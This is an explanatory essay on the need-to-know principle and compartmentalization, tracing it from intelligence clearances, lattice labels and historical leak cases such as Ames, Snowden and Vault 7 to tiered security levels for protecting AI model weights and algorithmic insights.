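# The need-to-know principle and compartmentalization, from intelligence agencies to AI labs

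## What need-to-know means and how compartments are defined

Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets a piece of secret information only if their duties require it, whatever their rank and however much the government trusts them. For example, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on Argentina can read Top Secret reports on Argentina and its neighbours. If she asks for a Top Secret file on Egypt, the office that holds it will refuse because her job doesn't require it.

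The Argentina desk is an example from Ross Anderson's *Boundaries* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*. According to Anderson, about a million American federal employees and contractors have a Top Secret clearance. If each of them could read everything at that level, one disloyal or careless person could expose all of it. An earlier edition of the chapter, *Multilateral Security* (2001), makes the general argument that the likelihood of abuse depends on how valuable the information is and how many people can reach it, and that pooling records in one system raises both.

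Compartmentalization applies the need-to-know rule to groups of secrets at once. An organisation sorts its secrets into compartments, each with its own access list and usually its own codeword. In the Second World War, the codeword Ultra covered British and American decrypts of German Enigma messages. Churchill received Ultra summaries in a dispatch box to which his own staff had no key.

AI companies have adopted the same rule to protect model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) bases its lower levels of protection for these insights largely on need-to-know practices that companies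 already have.

### Clearance, reading in and a present duty

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, writes the current US rules for compartmented intelligence, officially called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) defines SCI as classified intelligence "concerning or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes" that agencies must keep inside formal access control systems. A person must pass three separate tests to read an SCI document.

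A clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with information up to a given level. Each document is marked with a corresponding level, called its classification. According to *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, officials originally marked information Secret if its loss could cost lives and Top Secret if its loss could cost many lives. The criteria later expanded to include economic harm and political embarrassment. Higher clearances require more vetting. A Secret clearance may involve a search of fingerprint files, while a Top Secret clearance can also involve checks on the past five to fifteen years of someone's employment.

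The person must also be read in, meaning formally admitted to the compartment and told its rules. A trade-press article, ClearanceJobs' *What Is Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2014), uses "read in" for SCI access in general. Under *Controlled Access Programs*, ODNI's directive on setting up and running compartments, admission requires vetting beyond the ordinary clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a place on a defined access list. An older word for this step is indoctrination, which Anderson explains by the special handling rules that can come with a codeword. For example, people with Ultra access could never go anywhere they might be captured.

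The remaining requirement is need-to-know itself, meaning that a person's current duties require the information. Under the ODNI directive, cleared staff "with a justified need-to-know" are generally eligible for a compartment. For especially sensitive compartments, the Director can also limit how many people have access, or restrict it to named people or particular posts.

A person can easily pass some of the tests and fail another. Suppose the Egypt file carries a codeword, and the analyst worked on Egypt until last year. She still has her clearance, she was read in at the time, and her name may still be on the list, but she should not get the file because her duties have changed. Her successor on the Egypt desk has the duty and perhaps the clearance, but he still has to wait until someone reads him in.

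Anderson, Stajano and Lee make fun of the typical corporate security policy, whose third line restricts data to "those with a 'need-to-know'" but which leaves out who determines that need, or how. In the American system, each agency designates staff to manage access to its compartments, and a central database called Scattered Castles records who has been admitted to which ones. Someone must still judge whether a particular analyst's work requires a particular file, and that person often knows the file better than the analyst's work.

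When a threat to life is imminent, ODNI allows the head of an agency to disclose compartmented intelligence to an American who would not otherwise qualify. This exception applies when the normal channels would take too long, which generally means less than twelve hours are available. The agency must remove what it can from the intelligence, tell as few people as possible, and report the disclosure to whoever produced the information within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits.

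ODNI also limits when agencies can create compartments. There are three tiers: control systems, such as the Human Intelligence Control System, compartments within them, and sub-compartments within those. Unless a statute requires the compartment, the Director must find that the threat to the information is exceptional, that ordinary clearance rules cannot protect it, and that every other way of limiting access would leave an unacceptable risk. Every compartment is reviewed each year and ends if the Director does not re-validate it. An agency can keep a compartment's existence secret only with the Director's approval, and only if knowing that it exists would reveal part of what it protects.

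Need-to-know is easily confused with least privilege, a related principle from computer security. Need-to-know limits what a person may learn, while least privilege gives a person or program only the powers needed for the task at hand. A technician may need to restart a server without needing to read any of the files on it, and an analyst may need to read a report but not edit it. Anderson, Stajano and Lee describe an official with a Top Secret clearance whose computer session starts at the unclassified level and rises to Confidential only when she opens a Confidential email. Her clearance stays the same, but the software acting for her never has more access than it has needed so far.

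### Labels and the lattice

Classification levels on their own are simple to put into a computer because they are ranked, and a reader cleared for one level can see everything at or below it. A single ranking can't represent codewords, which divide information between groups of people with equal clearances. The lattice model handles both levels and codewords.

A label is a pair (L, C), where L is a level and C is a set of codewords, possibly empty. Documents have labels and so do people. One label dominates another when it is at least as high and includes all of the other's codewords:

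(L1, C1) dominates (L2, C2) exactly when L1 ≥ L2 and C1 ⊇ C2.

A person may read a document only if the person's label dominates the document's. Someone at (Top Secret, {}) can therefore read ordinary Secret files but not one marked (Secret, {Crypto}). That file's label doesn't dominate the reader's either, because Secret is below Top Secret, so neither label ranks above the other.

Even when neither of two labels ranks above the other, there is a lowest label above both, which has the higher of the two levels and every codeword on either label. There is also a highest label below both, which has the lower level and only the codewords the two labels share. An ordering in which every pair has these two labels is called a lattice.

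| Two labels | Does one dominate? | Least label above both | Greatest label below both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Top Secret, {}) and (Secret, {}) | Yes, the Top Secret one | (Top Secret, {}) | (Secret, {}) |
| (Top Secret, {}) and (Secret, {Crypto}) | No | (Top Secret, {Crypto}) | (Secret, {}) |
| (Secret, {Desert Storm}) and (Top Secret, {Umbra}) | No | (Top Secret, {Desert Storm, Umbra}) | (Secret, {}) |
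| (Top Secret, {Crypto}) and (Secret, {Crypto, Foreign}) | No | (Top Secret, {Crypto, Foreign}) | (Secret, {Crypto}) |

A document that combines material with two different labels should carry the lowest label that covers both. In Anderson's example, an analyst writes a report from one source marked Secret Desert Storm and another marked Top Secret Umbra. The report carries both restrictions, so in theory only someone who has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to both the Desert Storm and Umbra groups can read it.

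Not every collection of labels is a lattice. Anderson and colleagues draw a small lattice whose top element is (Top Secret, {Crypto, Foreign}) and point out that it would not be a lattice without that element. The last pair in the table would have no label above both, so a document combining the two would have no valid label. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, notes that in systems with the most sensitive information, sometimes nobody holds the top clearance. The top label is still needed to complete the lattice.

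With N codewords there are 2^N possible sets, counting the empty one, so ten codewords give 1,024 sets and twenty give 1,048,576. Multiplying by the number of classification levels gives the number of possible labels. Anderson reports that some intelligence agencies have had more than a million combinations active. Sandhu stresses that few of the possible labels are used, and cites a lattice based on common military practice with four levels and eight codewords, in which 21 of the 4 × 2^8 = 1,024 possible labels were in use. Except in the top label, codewords were combined only in twos and threes, and none appeared below Secret. Both observations can hold, because forty codewords allow about 1.1 trillion sets, so an agency could have a million active and be using roughly one in a million.

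### The Bell-LaPadula rules

Labels on paper rely on people to respect them. In the early 1970s the US Air Force worried about mainframe computers that many users shared, where programs moved data about without anyone watching. The model that David Bell and Len LaPadula published in 1973 turned the labels into two rules for software:

- **No reading up.** A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
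- **No writing down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

The ban on reading up carries over the rule for paper documents. The ban on writing down was new, and it was meant to counter Trojan horses, programs that do their advertised job while secretly doing something else. If a user with a Secret clearance runs one, it can read whatever that user can read, but the ban on writing down keeps it from copying any of this into a file that people with lower clearances can open.

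Together, the two rules block any flow of information between two labels when neither ranks above the other. A program running at (Top Secret, {}) cannot read a (Secret, {Crypto}) file because it lacks the codeword, and cannot write to one because the file's level is too low. A program running at (Secret, {Crypto}) cannot read a (Top Secret, {}) file because the file's level is too high, and cannot write to one because people without the Crypto codeword can open it.

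The rule against writing down applies to programs, not to people. Sandhu explains that users cleared for Secret are trusted to write an unclassified memo without putting secrets in it, but their word processors are not, so the users have to log in at the unclassified level first. Taken literally, the rules also let an unclassified program damage a Secret file by writing to it, even though the program cannot read the file. Some systems therefore let programs write only at their own level.

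Labels enforce only part of need-to-know. In Sandhu's version of the model, a request must also pass a discretionary check against a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that file, and the file's owner can change the entries. The table can apply need-to-know to individuals. Even if an analyst has a codeword showing that she belongs to the group working on a subject, the table can deny her access to a particular file on that subject.

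It is a weaker barrier, however, as an example from Sandhu shows. Tom owns a private file and lets Dick read it but not Harry. Dick can copy the contents into a new file, which he owns and can show to Harry. A Trojan horse in a program Dick runs could also do the copying without his knowledge. If Tom and Dick work at Secret and Harry has no clearance, the label rules stop Harry from reading the copy, because it is Secret too, but they don't stop him if all three have the same label. An organisation that wants to be sure of keeping Harry out therefore cannot rely on the table and has to give the material its own codeword, which partly explains why codewords multiply.

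The two rules also depend on labels staying fixed. The computer scientist John McLean showed this with a hypothetical design called System Z, in which any user can ask the administrator to declassify a file temporarily. System Z satisfies both rules but protects nothing. Bell replied that the model did not allow labels to change, and McLean replied that the model had never ruled it out. Later versions explicitly require that labels either never change while the system runs or change only in ways that respect the security policy.

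Several groups developed the lattice model, though Bell and LaPadula became the best known for it. Roger Schell and two Air Force colleagues had an early version in 1972. Anderson thinks Kenneth Walter's group at Case Western deserves more credit, since it reached the main results first and passed on much of its work on files and directories, while the Air Force promoted Bell and LaPadula's work. Dorothy Denning systematized the theory from 1976 onward.

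### Combining compartments and releasing summaries

Anderson argues that lattice models solve only the easy half of the problem, which is keeping information apart. An agency can label three bodies of information Secret Tulip, Secret Daffodil and Secret Crocus, and the operating system will keep them separate. But he says the models "offer little help" with what users of intelligence systems mostly need, which is to combine data from different compartments and to release sanitized summaries, versions of a secret document rewritten so that people outside its compartment may read them.

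In the lattice, combined information takes the lowest label that covers all its sources, so fewer people may be able to read it. An officer who holds only Umbra cannot open the combined Umbra and Desert Storm report, and neither can an officer who holds only Desert Storm, though each may have supplied half of it. Adding a source can add a codeword to the label but never remove one. Likewise, a program that has read a Secret Crypto file and then a Top Secret Daffodil file must mark everything it writes afterwards, including its own temporary files, Top Secret Crypto Daffodil. Engineers tried workstations that raised labels automatically as data moved, but Anderson, Stajano and Lee report that the labels rose too far and too fast when the system was designed correctly. The resulting products were better at keeping information apart than at sharing it.

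A system can instead classify combined data at a higher level than the compartments it came from. Saudi Arabia's system for managing the Haj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, classified most compartments as Confidential and combinations of them as Secret. Visa records and the list of government guests, for example, were each Confidential but Secret together. This rule works where there is a spare level above the compartments at which somebody may see everything. In many intelligence systems, the users are already at the highest level and the data's owners do not want a level that gives access to everything, so each combination in effect becomes another compartment to manage.

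Sanitizing fits even less well because of a mathematical property of lattices. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. A sanitizing office deliberately breaks this rule. It may receive raw reports and send cleaned summaries to ordinary readers, but raw reports must never go directly to those readers. Sandhu notes that designers usually treat such cases as exceptions outside the lattice framework. In practice, someone receives the authority to move material to a lower level, and security then depends on that person's judgement or on the program that checks their work.

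A computer can compare two labels, but working out what a hostile reader could infer from a paragraph takes someone who knows the source. The official rules reflect this. For certain older intelligence, an agency may reuse another agency's material in its own reports if it first removes every reference to sources, methods, activities and the producing agency, and anything that would let a reader infer them. Otherwise it needs the originator's consent. ODNI wants users who are unsure what could be inferred to ask the originator before passing anything on.

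Governments seem to have taken these problems into account in practice, though Anderson does not treat the lattice itself as wrong. The attacks of September 2001 led to orders to share more. In the third edition of the textbook, published after those orders, Anderson found that governments still used mandatory label rules to separate unclassified, Secret and Top Secret systems. But agencies now appeared to rely mostly on discretionary controls, the kind that failed in Tom's case, for the compartments above Top Secret.

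## What compartments have prevented and cost in intelligence work

Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees and 50 secrets, and each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking everything they can read. The numbers are invented, but they show which risks compartments reduce. If n people can read a secret and each leaks independently with yearly probability p, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

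1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that at least one person leaks in a given year is about 2% for a group of 20 and 63% for a group of 1,000. If all 1,000 employees can read everything, the agency has a 63% chance each year of losing all 50 secrets. Suppose it instead creates 50 compartments of 20 people, each holding one secret. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, since the same 1,000 people work there, but each secret has only a 2% chance of leaking.

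Five computer administrators who can see all 50 compartments add a 0.5% yearly chance that one of them exposes everything. They make up 0.5% of the staff but account for about a fifth of the expected losses. The number of people who can read each secret also grows if employees keep access to their old compartments. If they change compartments every two years, it reaches 100 within ten years.

| Arrangement | Readers per secret | Yearly chance that a given secret leaks | Secrets lost per year, on average |
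|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything | 1,000 | 63% | 32 |
| 50 compartments of 20 | 20 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| The same, plus five administrators | 25 | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| 50 compartments, with access kept from four earlier jobs | 100 | 9.5% | 4.8 |

Real leaks are not independent. Spies recruit friends and relatives, and one recruiter can place several people. The Soviet agent Arnold Deutsch recruited at least four people at Cambridge University in the 1930s, according to *History Today* (2015), a note for staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Employees in the same office may share a grievance, and a thief who breaks into a shared computer system can reach many compartments at once. The value of p also differs from person to person, since a foreign intelligence service will pay more for someone who can see everything. A short access list may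 lower p, because its members know that investigators would have few suspects.

### Ultra

The rules for Ultra, the Allied decrypts of German messages, allowed few people in field commands to read them. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a declassified study for the US Communications Intelligence Board, reproduces the regulations that took effect in Europe in April 1944. Only officers with an "absolute need to know" could see the decrypts. At an army headquarters, that meant the commander, the chief of staff, the heads of intelligence and operations, and a few others whom the commander approved by name. Commands below that level normally received no decrypts. Every reader signed a form acknowledging the penalties for disclosure, which would still apply after the war. Officers lost access automatically when they left their posts, so turnover did not increase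 the number of people with access.

The regulations also limited what readers could do with the information. They could not attack a ship or position that Ultra had revealed unless a plane or patrol had also gone to look for it. Their orders to units outside the list could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation. A postwar review of Ultra in US Army field commands, now in the NSA records, describes an example from March 1945, when a decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for Germany's western front. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours and bombed two or more similar targets nearby so that the choice of factories would not look suspicious.

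USCIB concluded that the regulations had protected the source and still let commanders make full use of it. It was judging its own side's work, but a result in the Atlantic supported its conclusion. The US Navy gave its captains submarine positions that supposedly came from radio direction-finding, and the Germans concluded that the Allies had invented better long-range detectors.

But the short list covered only the people who read Ultra. Thousands more produced it at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and one of them, John Cairncross, was a Soviet spy. He translated decrypts from Tunny, a cipher machine that senior German commanders used, and passed them to Moscow. The NSA found no evidence that British intelligence knew of this at the time. Cairncross later wrote that he never got to know anyone beyond his immediate colleagues, so the internal divisions did limit what he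 could learn from other sections, but they could not keep him from the decrypts he was assigned to translate.

The consequences were mild because the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany. Churchill had already been sending Stalin sanitized summaries about the coming German offensive at Kursk in 1943. Cairncross supplied more detail, and Stalin trusted intelligence more when his own spies had stolen it. Cairncross's material most likely helped the Soviet army prepare.

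### Walker, Howard and Ames

The US Navy once tried to compartmentalize its communications by giving groups of ships separate cipher keys. *Boundaries* explains that this failed because the Navy could send any ship anywhere without notice, and a ship that arrived without the local keys could not communicate. All 800 or so ships ended up with the same keys. This made operational sense, but it meant that a spy on one ship could betray the communications of the whole fleet. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold the keys to the Soviet Union and recruited his brother, his son and a friend to help.

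The damage an insider can do by misusing legitimate access depends heavily on what that person can see. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes two examples from the CIA. The agency hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and gave him details of certain Soviet operations while training him for a post in Moscow. It dismissed him in 1983, and he is believed to have begun selling those details to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in early 1985. Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the KGB that April. By mid-1988, investigators had counted 16 recruited agents whom the CIA had lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them, might have known details about seven more, and could not have known about the other six. Ames later admitted giving the Soviets information on more than a hundred Soviet and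 East European cases. Ten of the agents lost through his spying were executed.

Anderson attributes Ames's reach to long service, seniority and his work in counterintelligence, which looks for enemy spies. The committee's account suggests that the counterintelligence post mattered most. Ames was one grade below the top of the ordinary pay scale, but several supervisors thought little of him, and one described him as a "middleweight" who would rise no further. From September 1983, however, he ran the branch that checked whether the CIA's Soviet agents were genuine, so he could see every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. On 13 June 1985, he carried five to seven pounds of secret messages out of headquarters in plastic bags, including messages that identified more than ten of the most important agents.

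Need-to-know could hardly have kept those files from Ames, because his job was to read them, but it could have limited his access much more later. In 1989, a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means. Over the next two years, managers gave him posts with access to CIA operations in Western Europe and to data on American double agents. They also put him on a promotion panel, where he could read the personnel records of every operations officer at one grade. In June 1993, the FBI found about 144 classified documents in his work area, most of them unrelated to his duties.

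Access lists did help investigators find Ames. In 1991, a joint CIA and FBI team identified 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases. At the invented rate of 0.1% per person per year, a secret known to 198 people has an 18% chance of leaking each year. The team singled out 29 people for closer scrutiny, including Ames, and bank records then linked his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

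The CIA's other evidence for compartments is harder to interpret. In January 1986, the division responsible for Soviet operations sharply cut the number of people who could see new cases, and those cases seemed to survive. The restriction may explain this, but so may Ames's move from the division's daily work to language training the previous October. The apparent improvement led some officials to conclude that the problem, whatever it was, had gone away.

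Secrecy also slowed the search. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA had kept its first team to four people, partly to avoid alerting a possible spy. Later investigators hesitated to ask the FBI or the agency's own financial specialists for help. When the only investigator looking into Ames's money left for a two-month training course in January 1990, nobody took over. Ames's managers in his last post did not learn that he was under investigation until shortly before the FBI opened its full inquiry in 1993, so they had no reason to restrict what he could read.

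### Snowden and Vault 7

Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave a large collection of NSA files to journalists in 2013, was a system administrator. That role let him get around discretionary controls, which file owners can change, and reach a large number of compartments. According to Anderson's *Boundaries*, a few stayed closed to him. One held details of which cryptographic systems the NSA could break and how. The agency marked these details "extremely compartmented information", which Anderson compares to an extra level above Top Secret. Ordinary compartments do little to stop an administrator whose powers cover the whole system, so stopping one requires compartments that are protected separately.

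In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. The range is so wide because nobody was monitoring users on the network. For the same reason, the agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The task force acknowledged that if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead, the CIA might still not have known. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former programmer in the unit that built the tools.

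Most of the sensitive tools on the network were not in compartments. Users shared administrator passwords, could open old data indefinitely, and faced no effective limits on copying files to removable drives. The investigators blamed a culture that had put "creativity and collaboration" ahead of security.

One folder on the same network, called Gold, was better protected. It held the final versions of the tools. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when the newer ones in Gold would have been easier to use. If Gold did escape the theft, the reason may have been compartmentalization or its size, since it held several terabytes and was harder to copy. The task force recommended dividing up the tools, the knowledge and the people who worked on them, and enforcing strict need-to-know. It put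 at least as much weight on monitoring, which it thought could have deterred or detected the theft and possibly prevented it.

### The cost of keeping secrets too closely

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, known as Magic. The joint congressional committee that investigated the attack found that the government had restricted Magic so tightly that many policymakers in Washington did not know about the most relevant intelligence on Japan. In a passage that USCIB reproduces, the committee's majority complained that officials had treated breaking the codes as more important than the information in the messages. The majority also noted that the government trusted numerous clerks, translators and technicians with Magic but not senior officials who could have acted on it. It thought paraphrases, in effect sanitized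 summaries, would have protected the source well enough. The restriction and the officials' ignorance are documented, but whether better-informed officials would have prepared for the attack is a matter of judgement.

The Army and Navy changed their rules soon afterwards, and Ultra reached American commanders under the new system. It still had costs, which the officers who handled Ultra in the field reported in the NSA review:

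- Army headquarters had to receive Ultra in a cipher that took much longer to decode than the machine ciphers at larger headquarters, where the same number of staff could handle at least three times as many messages. The Army had adopted this rule in North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun a headquarters, and kept it in Western Europe after the danger had mostly passed.
- Where an army and its supporting air command shared one receiving unit, some officers spent much of the day driving to collect messages. The delays may have made some of the intelligence useless.
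- Commands often admitted officers to Ultra because of their titles, while others who could have made better use of it stayed outside.
- Staff who were not on the list resented the officers who were, and this hampered the work.

These complaints came from officers who worked under the rules, but most of the complaints concern specific procedures that the Army could have changed while keeping the short list. They found good security fairly easy to achieve but perfect security impossible. Their hardest task was to stop commanders from acting on Ultra without a cover story, and even daily reminders did not always work.

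General Leslie Groves applied need-to-know to scientists used to sharing their results when he ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he described compartmentalization as the heart of security and argued that it also kept people focused on their own work. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, complained that it delayed the bomb because scientists could not put together facts from different compartments. Both men were generalising from experience, and there was no similar project without compartments for comparison.

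Richard Feynman, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, described a more specific problem in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was producing uranium for the bomb, but its staff did not know enough physics to store it safely. Some Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would need, but not that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons. Emilio Segrè, a colleague visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger, and the laboratory sent Feynman to inspect the plant and explain the physics to its staff. Once they had this information, they changed the design, which removed the hazard. Feynman was telling the story thirty years later, and his view that the plant would otherwise have blown up is his opinion.

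Los Alamos had fewer internal barriers because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted scientists to discuss one another's problems. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945. Free discussion probably gave him a broader picture, but even strict compartments would have left him with much of what he gave away, because he worked in the theoretical division on implosion, the method of detonating that bomb. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviets but could offer only rough sketches and descriptions of what he had seen.

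### September 2001 and "need to share"

The 9/11 Commission, set up by Congress and the president, found a deadlier example of information not reaching the people who needed it. In January 2000, the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a visa to enter the United States. By March, it had learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. On September 11, they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

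In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission criticised excessive classification and compartments, and urged agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture with one of "need to share". Compartments were only part of its explanation. FBI staff had also misunderstood legal limits on passing intelligence to criminal investigators, and no one was clearly responsible for following the case across agencies. The failure to pass on the information is well documented, but the commission did not conclude that sharing it would have stopped the attacks, since the plotters might have adapted.

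Agencies then opened many of their systems to more users. Critics of this change blame it for the mass leaks that followed. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables. Manning had access to them because the department had put them on a network it shared with the military. After the leak, the department cut off that access.

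Defenders of sharing reply that the military could have let analysts search the cables without letting one of them copy the whole collection unnoticed. In a 2011 executive order, President Obama similarly told agencies to keep sharing classified information but to monitor their networks for insider threats. Vault 7 gives this reply some support, because the CIA lost those tools from one unit's own network, which lacked monitoring. In the arithmetic, wider sharing raises n, while monitoring can lower p or limit how much a leaker takes. Monitoring is less effective against someone who copies only what the job requires, as Cairncross and Fuchs could.

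Agencies cannot easily have both wide searches and strict compartments. XKeyscore, an NSA search system revealed in Snowden's files, covers material that used to be divided among many compartments. If each result kept its original codewords, few analysts could read it, and the search would be little use. Dropping the codewords lets a single analyst read material from all those compartments. In *Boundaries*, Anderson asks how an agency that has dropped them would stop another spy like Ames.

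## How AI labs divide up their secrets

AI companies have two main kinds of technical secrets to protect, model weights and algorithmic insights, and they differ enormously in size. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take almost two days. A company can keep the weights on a few servers and watch for unusually large transfers. An algorithmic insight, by contrast, may fit in one sentence. Researchers write it into code and documents, discuss it in meetings and chat channels, and remember it after they leave for a competitor.

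In 2024, RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which defines five levels of protection. The second level already requires companies to keep weights only on servers, not laptops, which rules out many attacks on employees' devices. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to protect models from the most capable states, with strict internal partitions and network links that carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks companies could build them today with proven technology.

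Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's work to insights, think that isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Some of the most valuable insights are hard to protect because they are simple. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying most language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call, whereas a thief would have to copy a custom training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

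A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model. A stolen insight is useless without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but a rival that has them can use it in every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, so an insight that halves it is worth about eight months of average progress.

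Protecting a model's weights also helps protect the insights used to make it, because someone who has the weights can sometimes work out how the company made them. RAND therefore treats security for weights as the starting point for protecting insights. A company that expects attackers to go after the weights can still aim for different security levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

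### RAND's five levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for attackers with different resources, and which defences would work against them. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict, and adjusted them. They also interviewed eight experts individually.

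Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which a company could lose an insight, in nine categories that include software flaws, bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers. They took 38 of these from the report on model weights. The six new routes include careless conversations, former employees and hidden microphones, and most of them exist because people can see, hear or remember an insight. The workshop participants worried most about spies and talkative staff, whom technical controls alone cannot stop. Employees can't reveal an insight they never learned, and the scheme's central principle is compartmentalization.

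Each insight security level (ISL) should stop a particular class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources of the attack | How the company divides its insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | No compartments |
| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing |
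| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access | Codewords, access lists and logged transfers |
| ISL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| ISL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate staff and buildings |

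### Dr. Chen and the training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on a separate team that chooses the training data. To decide which data to prioritise, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

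If the company has no compartments and little security, Dr. Chen asks in a chat channel and a colleague pastes in the whole recipe, where dozens of employees can see it. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its communications, but anyone who can log in can open any team's files, so Dr. Chen reads the full recipe in the training team's repository. An intruder who steals her password can read it too, along with every other team's insights.

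At ISL2, the training team limits its repository to its own members and people with an explicit need. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, asks her manager for information, and the manager asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An intruder in her account would get that summary and her own team's files, but not the training recipe. This separation relies on managers' judgement and habits. It costs little but goes against the open sharing many AI researchers are used to.

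At ISL3, the habit becomes a system of formal compartments much like those of an intelligence agency. The training team's insights have the codeword ALPINE, and the data team's have SUMMIT. Each compartment has its own non-disclosure agreement and an access list that the company's login system enforces. The codewords don't hint at the contents, and the company keeps the list of their meanings secret.

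A researcher who has been read in to ALPINE now writes a sanitized summary for Dr. Chen. The person in charge of ALPINE authorizes the transfer, which goes through a logged channel. The transfer also sets off an alert, because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An intruder in Dr. Chen's account would get about as much as at ISL2, but would find it harder to collect insights from other compartments, because a series of requests to different teams would stand out in the logs.

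At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not decrypt ALPINE's files. Two people must approve Dr. Chen's summary, and her copy carries a unique mark, so if it turns up at a competitor, the company can trace it to her and to the date of the transfer. The operating system also tags anything she writes that draws on the summary and restricts where she can send it. Like the labels on combined intelligence reports, these tags could spread until they cover most of her team's work.

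At ISL5, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and nobody may belong to both compartments. Dr. Chen does not know who works on ALPINE. She sends her request to an administrative office whose staff can see where requests come from and go to, but not their technical content, so they don't have a view into every case, as Aldrich Ames did in his post. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. No network connects the compartments. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the secrets of both would have to recruit someone in each or break into both buildings.

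Dr. Chen receives much the same summary at every level from ISL2 upward. The higher levels change who checks it, how it reaches her and what else an intruder could reach from her account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that, at the top two levels, an attacker who took over all of SUMMIT's systems would learn nothing about ALPINE. This is slightly overstated, because the summary would be on those systems. How much it reveals depends on the person who wrote it. A detailed account of which data help the recipe most might let an expert guess part of the recipe, and encryption would not prevent that.

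The summary may also not answer Dr. Chen's question, because the person who wrote it knows the recipe but not her team's plans. At ISL2 she can ask the head of the training team to clarify, but at ISL5 every follow-up has to go through the office, the two researchers, the security officer and the handover again.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts agreed that insights need sophisticated compartments and that insiders and foreign spies are among the main risks. They also largely agreed on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2, but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielded buildings. Several experts from conventional computer security doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

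The other dispute was over lost productivity. Restrictions become noticeable at ISL3, and at ISL4 and ISL5 they would probably change how the whole company works. ISL5 bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's insights are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

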